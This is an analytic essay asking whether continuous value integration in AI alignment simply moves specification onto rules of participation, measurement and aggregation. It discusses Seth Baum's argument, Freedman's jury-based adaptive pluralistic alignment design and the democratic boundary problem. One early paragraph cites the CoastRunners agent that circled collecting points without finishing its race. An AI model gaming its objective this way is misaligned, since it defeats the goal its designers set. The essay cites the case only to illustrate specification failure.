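# Whether continuous value integration only relocates specification to the aggregation rules

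## Continuous value integration and the objection to it

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. Every approach has to settle where the values come from and when they enter the system. In the simplest approach, developers choose the values, or the examples from which the system will learn them, and the system then acts on that choice. In continuous value integration, a network of people and machines instead keeps collecting people's values and updating the system's behaviour from them, so that no single decision permanently sets the system's aims.

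One objection is that continuous value integration only moves specification up a level, from the values to the rules for handling them. Before a network can integrate anything, somebody has to decide who takes part, how to find out what they value, how much each contribution counts, how to combine the contributions, and how the rules themselves may change. Each of these decisions is a specification because it fixes in advance part of what the system will aim at or how it will decide. People who press this objection sometimes mean only that something must always come first. Sometimes they mean that the whole exercise therefore gains nothing over writing the values down once, which is a much stronger claim and needs a separate argument.

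### The case against fixing values once

The most familiar worry is that whoever writes the values will get them wrong. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this is close to unavoidable. Someone buying a product weighs its price, safety, reliability, sustainability and looks, and thinks of more criteria on reflection. Even if the buyer stops at 24, it is unclear what number expresses elegance, whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and whether the scores combine in any simple way. Most human values are also implicit, so people rely on them without noticing and cannot list them. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for a system to maximise, will also leave things out, and a strong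 optimiser will exploit the omissions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mentions a real case in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race.

This is a good argument against hand-written objectives but a much weaker one against fixing values once. Heylighen holds that large language models absorb human values from their training texts without anyone writing a utility function, and he notes that their weights stay frozen after training. On his account, a system can therefore have values that nobody wrote by hand but that were fixed when training ended, so the case for continuing to update them needs a further reason.

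Disagreement about values calls for a fair procedure, but not necessarily a continuous one. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, borrows from John Rawls the observation that reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value and that evidence and argument will probably not bring them to agree. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else of it, and building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel warns that this could end in domination. A single well-conducted global vote would address that worry as well as any vote can.

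Repetition is necessary only when values change or people discover that they were mistaken. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm for the first case in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*. A planning model breaks a task that is too hard for people to judge into subtasks that an AI of roughly human ability can solve and judge. At regular intervals, the trainers re-align that human-level AI to people and then use it to train the planner, so that changes in human values reach the more capable system. The paper is a roadmap without experiments, and it depends on the untested hypothesis that a whole assembled from well-aligned parts will itself be well aligned. Its example of how this can fail is an agent that books a table at every restaurant anyone likes and only afterwards looks for one that suits the whole party. The pseudo-code also represents the people whose values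 matter by a single letter, H, and the algorithm does not specify how H comes to have one set of values.

Gabriel wants values to stay revisable because people can be wrong about morality. People in the past accepted serious injustices, and people now are probably doing the same, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. This is somewhat at odds with Mai and colleagues, because a system that tracks changing values will follow a population into a moral error as readily as out of one. Frequent updating keeps the system current, but whether it also improves the system depends on what changes people's values.

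### Proposals for a collective

Some writers want to make people part of the system, not only retrain a model at intervals. Craig Kaplan (2024), in *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, a white paper from his company iQ, describes a network of millions of human and AI agents that solve problems together on a common symbolic architecture. He claims that the network can be transparent and auditable even if the individual AI agents are opaque, as today's language models are, much as a society can have laws without inspecting anybody's brain. He writes that all participating humans and their associated AI agents would have a vote on the ethics and behaviour of the whole system, and that the design includes mechanisms for updating the system's alignment. He does not guarantee that its values will stay as they are. He says that iQ has developed many methods for resolving conflicts between values,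 but the white paper describes none of them.

That omission matters because the objector expects to find the specification in the methods for resolving conflicts. Kaplan himself complains that software developers in Silicon Valley often write the "constitutions" that some companies give their models, and he doubts whether such documents represent global human values. The same question applies to whoever wrote his network's voting rules, and to the decision to let a person's AI agents share in the vote.

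Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI, proposes a different design in a guest post for VentureBeat. He models it on schools of fish, which move together although each fish reacts only to its neighbours. A thousand people would split into 200 conversations of five, since conversation degrades in larger groups. An AI agent in each group distils the discussion and shares it in a neighbouring group as a participant would, so that ideas spread through the whole population and it converges on an answer. Rosenberg stresses that swarms do this without votes or polls. He claims that the method could lead to a superintelligence inherently aligned with human values, because it would consist of people.

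His evidence is a study in which 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar that held 659. Answering a survey alone, the average person was off by 361, and the mean of all the survey answers was off by 163. After four minutes of text chat in 47 linked groups, the same people produced an estimate that was off by 82. Taken at face value, this is an impressive improvement in estimating, but it has no obvious bearing on values, because the experimenters could check the estimates against a count of the gumballs.

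Heylighen's own version is the least specific. He expects a "Global Brain" to develop, a planetary network in which humans and AI continuously exchange data, insights and suggestions and compensate for one another's limitations. He describes this likely development in a few sentences and gives no procedure for combining participants' values. He adds that cooperation will work better the more their values already agree, so the network he describes partly depends on agreement about values as well as producing it.

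Gabriel distinguishes two approaches that help to classify these schemes. In the aggregationist approach, an AI system collects people's ethical preferences and combines them in real time, so that its decisions follow what people value at the moment. In the democratic approach, people choose the principles the system works under through voting, discussion and civic engagement. Here Gabriel draws on Mahendra Prasad's proposal for tiers of authority, in which low-level rules may come from delegated processes while the system's "constitution" requires stronger endorsement. Rosenberg's swarm belongs with aggregation, although its members deliberate. Kaplan's network seems intended to combine both approaches, with a stream of human input and a vote on the system's overall ethics.

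Gabriel thinks aggregation faces formidable obstacles, because preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want, they are often inconsistent, and maximising their satisfaction takes no account of who gets what. He views the democratic approach more favourably, but it also requires prior decisions. Before people can vote on principles for AI, someone must choose a voting process and a forum, and decide whether individuals or states have the votes. He says this could lead to a regress.

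### The objection in steps

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the fullest statement of the objection. The paper is about two older ideas. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The other is "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine learns morality from the people around it, as a child does. Baum points out that both are forms of social choice, because they derive a group decision from individual views. Any scheme for integrating values continuously does the same.

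1. Society has no single aggregate ethical view. It has many, and which of them a process arrives at depends on whose values it counts (standing), how it finds those values out (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation).
2. To guide an AI system, a process must arrive at one view. It must therefore embody some answer on standing, on measurement and on aggregation.
3. A running process can reconsider those answers, but its initial set-up determines how it does so.
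4. The process therefore cannot supply its own first answers. Someone must give them before it starts.
5. Different answers can produce very different behaviour, and some of that behaviour could be catastrophic.
6. Whoever sets up the process therefore makes weighty ethical decisions in advance, and cannot "let the AI figure it out".

The first premise is hard to reject. A self-driving car may learn to go fast if it watches how an environmentalist drives, but to save energy if it asks her how she ought to drive. Seth Baum allows that aggregation stops mattering where everyone agrees, but whether everyone seems to agree may depend on who is asked and how.

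The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which he supports with the history of voting rights. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A democracy can change who votes, but existing voters make that change through the existing procedure. The example establishes the premise, but it also makes it harder to argue that the first rule of standing fixes who has standing later. That rule determined who made the decision, yet an all-male electorate still produced a mixed one.

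The argument is weaker about who must decide. Seth Baum assigns the job to AI designers throughout, but his premises support only the claim that somebody must answer the three questions before the process begins. That could be a legislature or an international assembly. Giving the decision to such a body would not escape the objection, since the body has rules too, but it bears on the separate complaint that engineers are imposing their ethics on everyone else.

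How much the objection weakens the case for social choice depends on why designers want to use it. Seth Baum considers several reasons. Designers may hope to abstain from ethics by passing the question to society, and he concludes that this hope fails completely. They may instead want people to have a say in decisions that affect them. That reason survives in a weaker form, since he concedes that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their own views. Designers might also appeal to the wisdom of crowds and argue that many people will produce better values than a few. This argument needs a standard for judging which values are better. If the standard is the crowd's own view, the argument is circular, and if it is anything else, the designers have already chosen an ethical view. The gumball study doesn't resolve this problem because it had an independent standard, the count of 659,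 and nobody has a standard for questions of value that all the participants would accept.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. (Kevin Baum is not Seth Baum, whose paper he and Slavkovik cite in support.) They distinguish moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a choice, such as consequences, duties and rights, into one evaluation, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgments. In their example, a content-moderation system must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked child but is also a historic document in the public domain. The result depends on how the system combines the considerations, even though the facts about the photograph stay the same. If it counts the considerations in favour of each option,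 leaving the picture up wins by two to one. If it compares only the weightiest consideration for each option, the two options tie on one way of ranking them. If any single consideration against an option can veto it, both options may be impermissible.

Faced with that choice, a developer may prefer to ask a large number of people what they would do and follow the result. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only relocates the moral problem. The developer no longer decides how to weigh dignity against history, but now has to decide whom to ask, how to represent their answers and which aggregation procedure to apply, and these decisions also need moral justification. They add that the relocation is often opaque, because the choices are hidden in a learned model or an ill-defined procedure. This second objection is separate from the first. It applies to a model trained on the ratings of people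 whom the public cannot identify, but it would not apply to a network that published its voting rules and followed them.

The two authors do not want to give up social aggregation either. They think that when people cannot agree on moral principles, the best available way to make decisions is one that makes its assumptions explicit, allows scrutiny and stays open to revision. Requiring openness to revision comes close to requiring continuous integration, provided that the revisions can change the aggregation rules as well as the values.

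### Notation, and two claims about relocation

A little notation makes it easier to say what moves and what does not. Let t count the rounds in which a system collects values and acts on them. Then

a_t = F(v_t; θ_t)

θ_(t+1) = G(θ_t, v_t)

Here a_t is the system's behaviour in round t, and v_t stands for the inputs, the values that the system has gathered from people in that round. The symbol θ_t stands for the constitutional layer: the rules on participation, measurement, weighting, aggregation and amendment in force at the time. F turns the inputs into behaviour under those rules. G is the amendment rule, which says what the constitutional layer will be in the next round. (The circumstances in which a system acts also affect what it does, and the notation leaves them out.)

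θ_t has already determined whose values enter v_t and in what form, so these inputs are not raw facts about humanity. G is itself part of θ, so an amendment can replace the amendment rule, but only if the old rule permits it.

With these symbols it is possible to tell apart three designs that discussions of "updating" often blur.

| Design | Inputs | Constitutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | v_t = v_0 in every round | θ_t = θ_0 in every round |
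| Updated values, fixed rules | v_t can change | θ_t = θ_0 in every round |
| Updated values and rules | v_t can change | θ_(t+1) = G(θ_t, v_t) |

The algorithm of Mai and colleagues updates values under fixed rules. The human-level AI changes as people change, but the training loop stays the same. Rosenberg's swarm, as he describes it in VentureBeat, looks like another case, because the conversations change within a fixed scheme of groups and agents. Kaplan's network is harder to classify. A vote on "overall system ethics" could be a vote on what the system should value, which is part of v_t, or on the voting rules, which would amend θ_t. The white paper does not specify which, although this determines how much of the system its members could ever change.

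The objection tends to mix two claims. The weak relocation claim is that some constitutional layer must exist before integration can begin. The strong relocation claim is that continuous integration only moves specification, and so has no advantage over specifying values once.

The weak claim is almost trivially true. The first behaviour is a_0 = F(v_0; θ_0), which is undefined until θ_0 has a value. The first amendment is θ_1 = G(θ_0, v_0), which also depends on θ_0, including the version of G that θ_0 contains. Making the rules amendable does not help, because the system cannot amend rules it does not yet have. Seth Baum makes the same argument in words in his steps 2 to 4. The argument does not require that anyone chose θ_0 carefully, wrote it down, or knew they were choosing it.

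The strong claim does not follow from the weak one, as a toy case shows. Three people share a self-driving car under a simple θ_0 in which each person names a driving style and the majority wins. In round 0, two want to drive fast and one wants to save energy. By round 1, one of the fast drivers has switched to saving energy. A car with fixed values still drives fast, while a car that updates its values under the same fixed rule now saves energy. Both cars needed the same θ_0, but only the second does what most of its owners currently want. If that counts as an advantage, the weak claim is true in this case and the strong claim is false. Someone may fairly reply that the new majority is wrong and that the car with the old values is better, but that argument depends on the merits of the new values, and the need for a θ_0 does not support it.

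All three designs need a constitutional layer. Someone who fixes values once also has to decide whose values to use, how to identify them and how to reconcile them, even if the answer is "mine, by introspection". As Seth Baum points out, when one person builds an AI and chooses its ethics alone, that person is the only one with standing. Because all three designs share this need, it is not by itself a reason to prefer any of them.

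He sometimes leans towards the strong claim. He writes that the distinction between social choice and predetermined values may turn out to be insignificant, and gives the example of future generations: a system that counts them may act in much the same way whether it aggregates opinions or maximises welfare. But he says this depends on the details, and the example supports him. It shows that one decision about standing can matter more than the choice between a procedure and a list of values, but not that the procedure adds nothing after that decision.

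The weak claim means that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by building a system that takes input from people, and that a network isn't aligned simply because it includes people. The strong claim also requires an assumption about the rules real systems would have. An objector could argue that the starting rules would leave later inputs too little room to change anything important, although a rule can leave questions open that a list of values would settle. Or they could argue that people are as likely to go wrong in choosing rules as in choosing values, and no better able to correct the mistake afterwards. Either could be true of a particular design, but finding out would require examining that design's rules.

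## What is updated and what stays fixed in one working design

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a design in enough detail to examine its rules, with formulas, published code and a small trial. Rachel Freedman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to avoid value lock-in, in which an AI system keeps acting on the values of its own period and so discourages later moral change. She imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project had created AI, and that people still relied on a system with mid-century values. Developers could realign a system from scratch whenever values shift, but she expects many to postpone or skip this because of the cost. Her design does the expensive learning once and makes only cheap adjustments afterwards, so what future participants can change depends on what the first round of learning fixed.

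### Reward bases and personal weights

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers according to how much people would like them. Developers usually train one for everybody. In the first of Freedman's three stages, each participant gets a personal reward model of the form

R_n = w_n V

V is a set of K reward bases, functions that each score an answer on one dimension along which people's preferences differ. Participant n has a list of K weights, w_n, and the personal score R_n is the weighted sum of the K scores. If the two bases were brevity and warmth, and a participant's weights were 0.8 and 0.2, an answer that scored 1 for brevity and 3 for warmth would have a personal score of 1.4.

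The data at this stage are comparisons, in which a participant sees two answers and picks one. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the choices:

Pr(n prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_n(A) − R_n(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. Training adjusts V and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

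Freedman takes this method from *LoRe* (2025), by Bose, Xiong and colleagues. They tested it on PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries who gave feedback on conversations with language models. After dropping people with too few conversations, they randomly divided the remaining 1,286 into two halves and learned V from one half. They then froze V and fitted weights for the other half, using fewer than four comparisons per person on average. The method correctly predicted 71.0% of further choices in both halves, while a single reward model for everyone correctly predicted 64.0% in the first half and 61.0% in the second. This suggests that bases learned from some people can serve others. But both halves answered the same survey in the same period, and Freedman's design needs V to fit people who answer much later.

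Asking the original participants more questions would not settle this. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, studied a similar model with m raters who each judge n examples. For any given model, they prove that with probability at least 1 − p the gap between its error on the training data and its error in the wider population is at most

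(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(I/n + J))], where g = ln(2/p)

I measures how much the error varies within one rater's examples, and J measures how much the average error differs between raters. Increasing n, the number of examples each rater judges, shrinks I/n but has no effect on J, so the bound stays above zero if the number of raters is fixed. Adding raters brings it down to zero. The proof assumes that the raters come from the population the model will serve. If values change, future participants no longer belong to that population, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

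### The jury and the vote

The second stage runs each time the system answers a question. A language model writes a set of candidate answers, and the system draws a jury from its pool of personal reward models. Each juror ranks the candidates by the score R_n it gives them. A voting rule then combines the rankings to pick the system's answer.

Each juror at this stage is a formula that stands in for a person who once compared some pairs of answers, and it may rank answers on subjects that person never considered. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing methods of this kind for estimating each user's weights as a single point, with no measure of uncertainty. On a jury, this means that a vote is treated as equally certain whether the juror was fitted from five comparisons or five hundred.

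### Adding new participants

The third stage is the update. After enough time has passed for values to shift, the operators take some of the comparison questions from the original dataset and put them to a new group of people. They keep V as it is and look only for the weights that best explain the new answers:

w_new = the w that minimises the sum of −log Pr(each recorded choice), with R = wV

The new weights go into the pool, and later juries can include them. Because V is fixed and there are eight bases, each person's weights are only eight numbers, and finding them can take little data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tailored a model's responses using about ten answers from each user. In a test with real users, the tailored responses beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

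### Three centuries on one jury

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the design on past centuries. The version of *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML uses PRISM participants for the 21st century. She learned eight bases from the 1,029 participants who had recorded at least five preferences. For the 16th and 20th centuries, she used language models that another team had trained further on documents from those periods. She wrote ten short profiles for each century, including one of a 16th-century Russian Orthodox monk, and had the models answer the comparison questions as those people would.

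She first posed three yes-or-no questions: whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, whether husbands should have the final say over a couple's money, and whether the state should try and punish people accused of witchcraft. The 16th-century and 20th-century juries gave the conservative answer every time, and the PRISM jury gave the opposite one. A jury with equal numbers from all three centuries also gave the conservative answer to every question. V, the candidate answers and the voting method were the same throughout, so changing the jurors was enough to reverse all three answers. In this trial, the inputs could change the outcome even though the rules were fixed, which counts against the strong relocation claim. But the simulated people are a weak stand-in for real ones. The 20th-century jury voted for the state to punish witches, a view that most people who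 lived in that century probably didn't hold.

Freedman then gave the question about women's rights ten longer candidate answers and compared four voting rules. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes, Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests, the Borda count awards points by rank, and plurality counts only first-choice votes. The numbers under each rule identify the winning answer.

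| Jury | Jurors | Average correlation between rankings | Instant runoff | Copeland | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 10 | 0.050 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 20th century | 10 | 0.260 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| PRISM | 10 | −0.091 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| All three | 30 | 0.053 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For the PRISM jury, four rules produced three very different winners. They included answer 2, which is that God and nature have given men and women different roles, and answer 9, which raises the question of whether the law should still classify people as men and women at all. Answer 2 won under instant runoff, Freedman's main rule, although a PRISM jury had chosen "Yes" to equal rights when the only options were yes and no. The outcome therefore depended on the answers available to the jury as well as on the rule.

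The correlations help to explain this. An average of 1 would mean that all the jurors ranked the answers identically. For ten complete rankings, the lowest possible average is −1/9, or about −0.11, so the PRISM jurors disagreed almost as much as ten jurors can. Because their preferences had so little in common, the result depended heavily on the voting rule. The mixed jury is harder to explain. Freedman suggests that all four rules agreed because the "highly correlated" jurors from the two earlier centuries made up two thirds of it, but the average correlation among the 16th-century jurors was only 0.050, which is not high. These results come from one question and one jury of each kind, and she offers them as an illustration, not as an evaluation.

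In a later version of the paper, Freedman changes the first stage by adopting the six foundations of a psychological questionnaire (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) instead of learning V from data. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the candidate answers, and two fresh copies of it rated each answer from −2 to +2 on every foundation. The raters agreed exactly on 93.4% of the ratings. Since they were copies of one model, this agreement shows that the ratings are consistent but gives little independent evidence that they are right.

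Freedman also set each century's typical weights by hand, giving earlier periods more concern for loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, and less for equality. Each simulated person then made 20 comparisons, and she fitted their weights from those choices. She acknowledges that she did not estimate the profiles from historical data, and that the winner picked by a jury from a single century therefore follows largely "by construction". The later trial can test whether the method works, but it can't show how a real population's changing values would affect it. Anyone can at least read the list of six dimensions and object to it. Learned bases have no such labels, so Kevin Baum and Slavkovik's complaint about hidden choices applies more strongly to models that use them.

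### What each update leaves alone

The division between what changes and what stays is clearest part by part. Where the two versions differ, the table says so.

| Part of the design | What an update changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Personal weights | Adds a set of weights for each new participant | The weights of earlier participants |
| Reward bases, V | Nothing | The number of dimensions and what each one measures |
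| Pool of questions | Which questions from the pool the new participants answer | The pool itself, which dates from the first round |
| Moral dimensions used to generate candidates | Nothing | The six foundations in the later version (the earlier one only prompted for diverse answers) |
| Jury selection | Who is available to sit | The method, which is a random draw with equal seats for each period |
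| Voting rule | Nothing | The rule that the operators chose |
| Window length, if there is one | Which periods fall inside the window | The number of periods it covers |

The new weights belong to v_t and almost everything else belongs to θ_0, so Freedman's design updates values under fixed rules. The weights change only by addition, so someone who took part in the first round and later changed their mind is still represented on juries by their old opinions, unless the operators survey them again.

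### A concern that V leaves out

As an illustration, suppose V consists of the six moral foundations, and a later generation comes to care whether an AI system admits what it doesn't know. Answers A and B have identical ratings on all six foundations, but only A admits its uncertainty. Writing φ for an answer's ratings, every juror's preference between them is

R_n(A) − R_n(B) = w_n · (φ(A) − φ(B)) = w_n · 0 = 0

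Each juror is indifferent between A and B, whatever its weights are. If a thousand new participants compare A with B and all choose A, the model still predicts that each of them would choose A half the time. No adjustment of the weights can improve that prediction, so the answers provide no information for fitting them.

In practice, two answers usually differ in several ways, so the missing concern can distort the weights. Suppose that answers which admit uncertainty also tend to be less deferential to authority. The fitting will then give people who choose these answers for their candour a low or negative weight on authority. Their jurors will vote against authority on questions about parents or courts, even though the people themselves may not hold that view.

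Choosing better questions may not reveal the problem. Freedman wants future versions to ask the questions that give the most information about the new population's position in weight space. Shenfeld and colleagues already have such a method, which looks for pairs of answers where uncertainty about a user's weights makes the predicted preference most uncertain. A pair that differs only in candour has a difference of zero on every basis, so uncertainty about the weights adds none to the prediction, and this measure gives no reason to ask about the pair. Operators could still notice the gap if they also asked some questions at random and saw that the model kept failing to predict the answers. They would then have to learn or choose a new V, the resource-intensive step that the design is meant to avoid.

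The permitted weights also limit what a juror can express. In the earlier version, weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. If all eight bases score A above B, every weighted average of them does too, so the system cannot represent anyone, now or later, as preferring B. The later version allows negative weights and removes this restriction. The restriction may have affected the first trial, where most of the simulated historical people ended up with nearly all their weight on a single basis. Freedman thinks this probably shows that the simulated data lacked variety. The same result could also occur if these people's views lay outside what the eight bases can express under the restriction, because the fitted weights would then stop at the edge of the permitted range.

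### The newest cohort's share

The rule for allocating seats determines how quickly a change in values can affect the outcome. Suppose the operators survey a new cohort in each period and give every cohort so far an equal share of the jury. The newest cohort has a third of the seats after three periods, as in Freedman's mixed jury, and a tenth after ten. If the jury instead includes only cohorts from the last L periods, the newest cohort's share settles at 1/L.

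The jury with no window gives every period equal seats. This may seem fair to past generations, but it makes each change of values harder to bring about than the one before. If ten cohorts share one view and every later cohort holds the opposite view, the new view needs eleven cohorts to gain a majority. With a window of four periods, it needs three.

Freedman also analyses a sliding-window jury of this kind and bounds its tracking error, which is how far the jury can be from the current population. One part of the bound covers mistakes in estimating the jurors' weights. The window's length enters that part only as a normalisation, so a longer window doesn't steadily increase or reduce it.

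A simpler bound, offered only as an illustration, shows how the length matters in other ways. Take the average weight that people put on one dimension, such as authority, and assume that

- this average moves by at most d from one period to the next;
- each period in the window supplies c jurors, drawn independently from its population, whose weights have a standard deviation of at most s;
- the average mistake in fitting the jurors' weights is at most e.

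The jury's expected distance from the current average is then at most

d(L − 1)/2 + s/√(Lc) + e

The first term grows with L because older cohorts are further out of date. The second shrinks because a longer window contains more jurors, so chance matters less. With s = 0.3 and c = 10, a window of three periods gives the lowest bound if values move by 0.02 per period, and a window of one period does if they move by 0.1. Whoever sets L is therefore partly guessing how fast values will change, before there is any record of it. The error being bounded is a distance between weights, so it only measures change along the dimensions in V. If V leaves out candour, a jury could match the current population's weights perfectly and still ignore it.

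### Who can change the fixed parts

Freedman describes the pipeline as modular. Better methods can later replace the voting rule and the current ways of learning the bases, selecting jurors and choosing questions. This is an advantage over a system that builds such choices into a single reward model, because an operator can rerun the same rankings under another voting rule and see whether the answer changes.

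Replacing V is harder than replacing the voting rule. A person's weights have no meaning apart from the bases they multiply, so a new V requires refitting every juror's weights from their stored comparisons. Those comparisons contain no information about a new dimension if the old questions never covered it. If the operators added such a dimension, say candour, they could ask new participants about it but would have to guess what earlier participants thought.

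Operators make these replacements. Freedman calls the jury's composition, the set of candidates and the voting rule "control surfaces" that operators can adjust for each deployment. She recognises that these choices and the selection of questions are normative, and warns that without transparency or public input, the process could look democratically legitimate while hiding unrepresentative results. Her design makes the choices easier to inspect but includes no procedure for participants to make them. New participants choose between pairs of answers, so someone who objects to the voting rule, or thinks that V lacks a dimension, has to persuade the operators.

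## Who takes part and how their values are measured

Freedman's operators must decide whom to survey before they can update their jury. The participants cannot make that decision, because it determines who the participants are. Political theorists call this the boundary problem and have written about it mainly since the 1980s.

### Deciding who the group is

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gives the example of a local referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm. Only city residents could vote, and many people thought regular commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. A referendum on who should vote would not have settled the matter, since the city would first have had to decide who could vote in that referendum.

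Frederick Whelan drew a general conclusion from such cases in 1983. In the passages that Arrhenius quotes, he says that democracy is a method for making group decisions, so it cannot settle the "logically prior matter" of who belongs to the group. This is the weak relocation claim applied to standing. Whelan thinks it should moderate the claims of people who call democracy the only legitimate way to make binding public decisions.

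One response is to take existing groups as given. The political theorist Robert Goodin (2011) calls this the communitarian view in *Democratically Binding*. He rejects it because it gives no democratic grounds for objecting to a community where only one person in a thousand can vote. The view also ignores effects on outsiders. For example, Sweden's parliament chose the site of the Barsebäck nuclear plant, and the Danes had hardly any say, although all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant.

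Many theorists prefer the all-affected principle, under which the people a decision affects should have influence over it. In Arrhenius's version, their influence should depend on how much they have at stake. Goodin's version covers everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He accepts that this points to a worldwide electorate in which everybody can vote on everything.

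### Who is affected before anyone has decided

Whelan objects that the all-affected principle leads to a regress. Before the affected people can vote, somebody must decide who they are. If that decision should also be democratic, the people it affects must make it, and somebody must first identify them too.

Arrhenius replies that nobody has to vote on who is affected. People can answer that question by weighing evidence and arguments about what a decision's consequences are and which of them matter. He points out that utilitarians don't use the principle of utility to decide what well-being is. This is a good defence of the all-affected principle as an ideal, but it gives less help to someone building a system. Theuns argues in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy* that nobody can settle objectively who meets such a standard, and that somebody must turn any standard into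 policy. A designer who adopts Arrhenius's answer therefore still has to specify a theory of which effects count.

The regress is not guaranteed to end by including everybody either. In his 2004 draft *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius wrote that it would obviously end once everybody was included. He later withdrew this, because nothing ensures that each step brings in more people. For example, ten people might decide that only five of them are affected, and those five might then decide that only the other five are.

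Another objection concerns timing. Suppose that group X must choose between two policies:

| | Effect on X | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | +10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | +5 | 0 |

David Miller, a critic of the principle, argues that Y is affected only if X chooses policy 1, so X would need to know the outcome before it could know who should take part. Arrhenius answers that Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, because that is the difference between the two outcomes for Y. This solves Miller's puzzle. In general, if u_i(o) is the value of option o to person i, and O is the set of options, one can write the person's stake as

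s_i(O) = max u_i(o) − min u_i(o), over all o in O

The formula depends on O but not on which option wins. People can therefore apply the all-affected principle before they know the decision, as long as they know the options. A referendum meets this condition because its question is set before voting starts. A system that integrates values continuously does not, because its designers must choose the first rule of standing before they know what options will come up in later rounds.

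Goodin proposes including everyone who might have a stake in anything. He argues that including unaffected people does no harm, because people who vote purely on their interests will vote at random when they have none at stake, so their votes will make no difference. He admits that this fails if they vote with a bias. It can also fail when they do vote at random. Suppose 1,000 affected people split 550 to 450, and a million others each toss a coin. The coin tosses cancel out on average, but the lead they produce has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, ten times the affected majority's lead of 100. The affected majority would therefore win only about 54% of the time. In a worldwide electorate, small groups would often lose control of matters that concern only them, unless the system measured people's stakes and weighted their votes accordingly.

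*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a narrower rule, which includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Developers could apply a similar rule to an AI system in advance, because they know roughly what they have authorised and equipped it to do. But they would then indirectly decide who is included whenever they gave the system new powers. For example, giving a chatbot control of a power grid would extend the rule to people who have never used the chatbot.

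Who should be included also depends on why people are taking part. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on the boundary problem, criticises other scholars for treating democracy as an ultimate value.

Arrhenius notes that if democracy is only a practical means to some other ideal, that ideal determines who should vote. Someone who values democracy for fairness will include the people with something at stake, while someone who values it for reaching correct answers will include the people likely to reach them, whether or not the result affects them.

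### Children, future people, animals and copies

Seth Baum considers several groups whose standing is in doubt. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so leaving children out could shift the values of a system that moderates conversation. Suppose 45% of people aged 15 and over support a proposal, and 70% of younger people do. Including the younger group would raise overall support from 45% to 51%, enough for the proposal to pass.

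Many of those children are too young to answer for themselves. Baum thinks excluding them may not matter much as long as their parents have standing. Goodin mentions a proposal to give parents extra votes to cast for their children, though he suspects grandparents would be more disinterested. If the parents in the example split like other adults and cast the extra votes according to their own opinions, support falls back to 45%, so the children formally have standing but don't affect the result.

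If a system counts the next ten generations equally with the present one, and all are the same size, people alive today have one vote in eleven. Nobody can survey future generations, so whoever speaks for them controls the outcome. Leaving them out is also risky because people generally care less about later generations than about their own. Baum warns that an AI system might let the present generation use up resources and pollute the planet at the expense of future generations.

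Goodin doubts that personal guardians would work over such distances. If everyone has two children, a person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin gives 256), and nobody can feel a parent's concern for so many strangers. He prefers public duties towards the future, perhaps enforced by a commissioner, and says that the law would have to specify what the state must and must not do. This may well protect future people better than a proxy vote, but it fixes part of the content in advance, so it is closer to specifying values than to integrating them.

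Some decisions determine whether certain possible people will ever exist. Baum's example is posthumans, people whom technology has radically enhanced. If a powerful AI system consults only humans, and they prefer to stay as they are, posthumans may never exist. Giving posthumans standing would mean counting their wish to exist too. Arrhenius's reply to Miller is hard to apply here because it requires comparing how good each outcome is for the same person, and posthumans don't exist in one of the outcomes.

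For animals, Baum considers robots that manage livestock. Robots that learn only from people could continue the abuses of factory farming, or make them worse if they copy a callous manager instead of a sympathetic farmhand. Robots that also learn from the animals might treat them better but reduce the food supply, and in the extreme case might set the animals free. Someone would still have to interpret what the animals want. Cows can't describe their values, so a programmer would have to infer them from behaviour or brain scans, which requires large assumptions about what it is like to be a cow.

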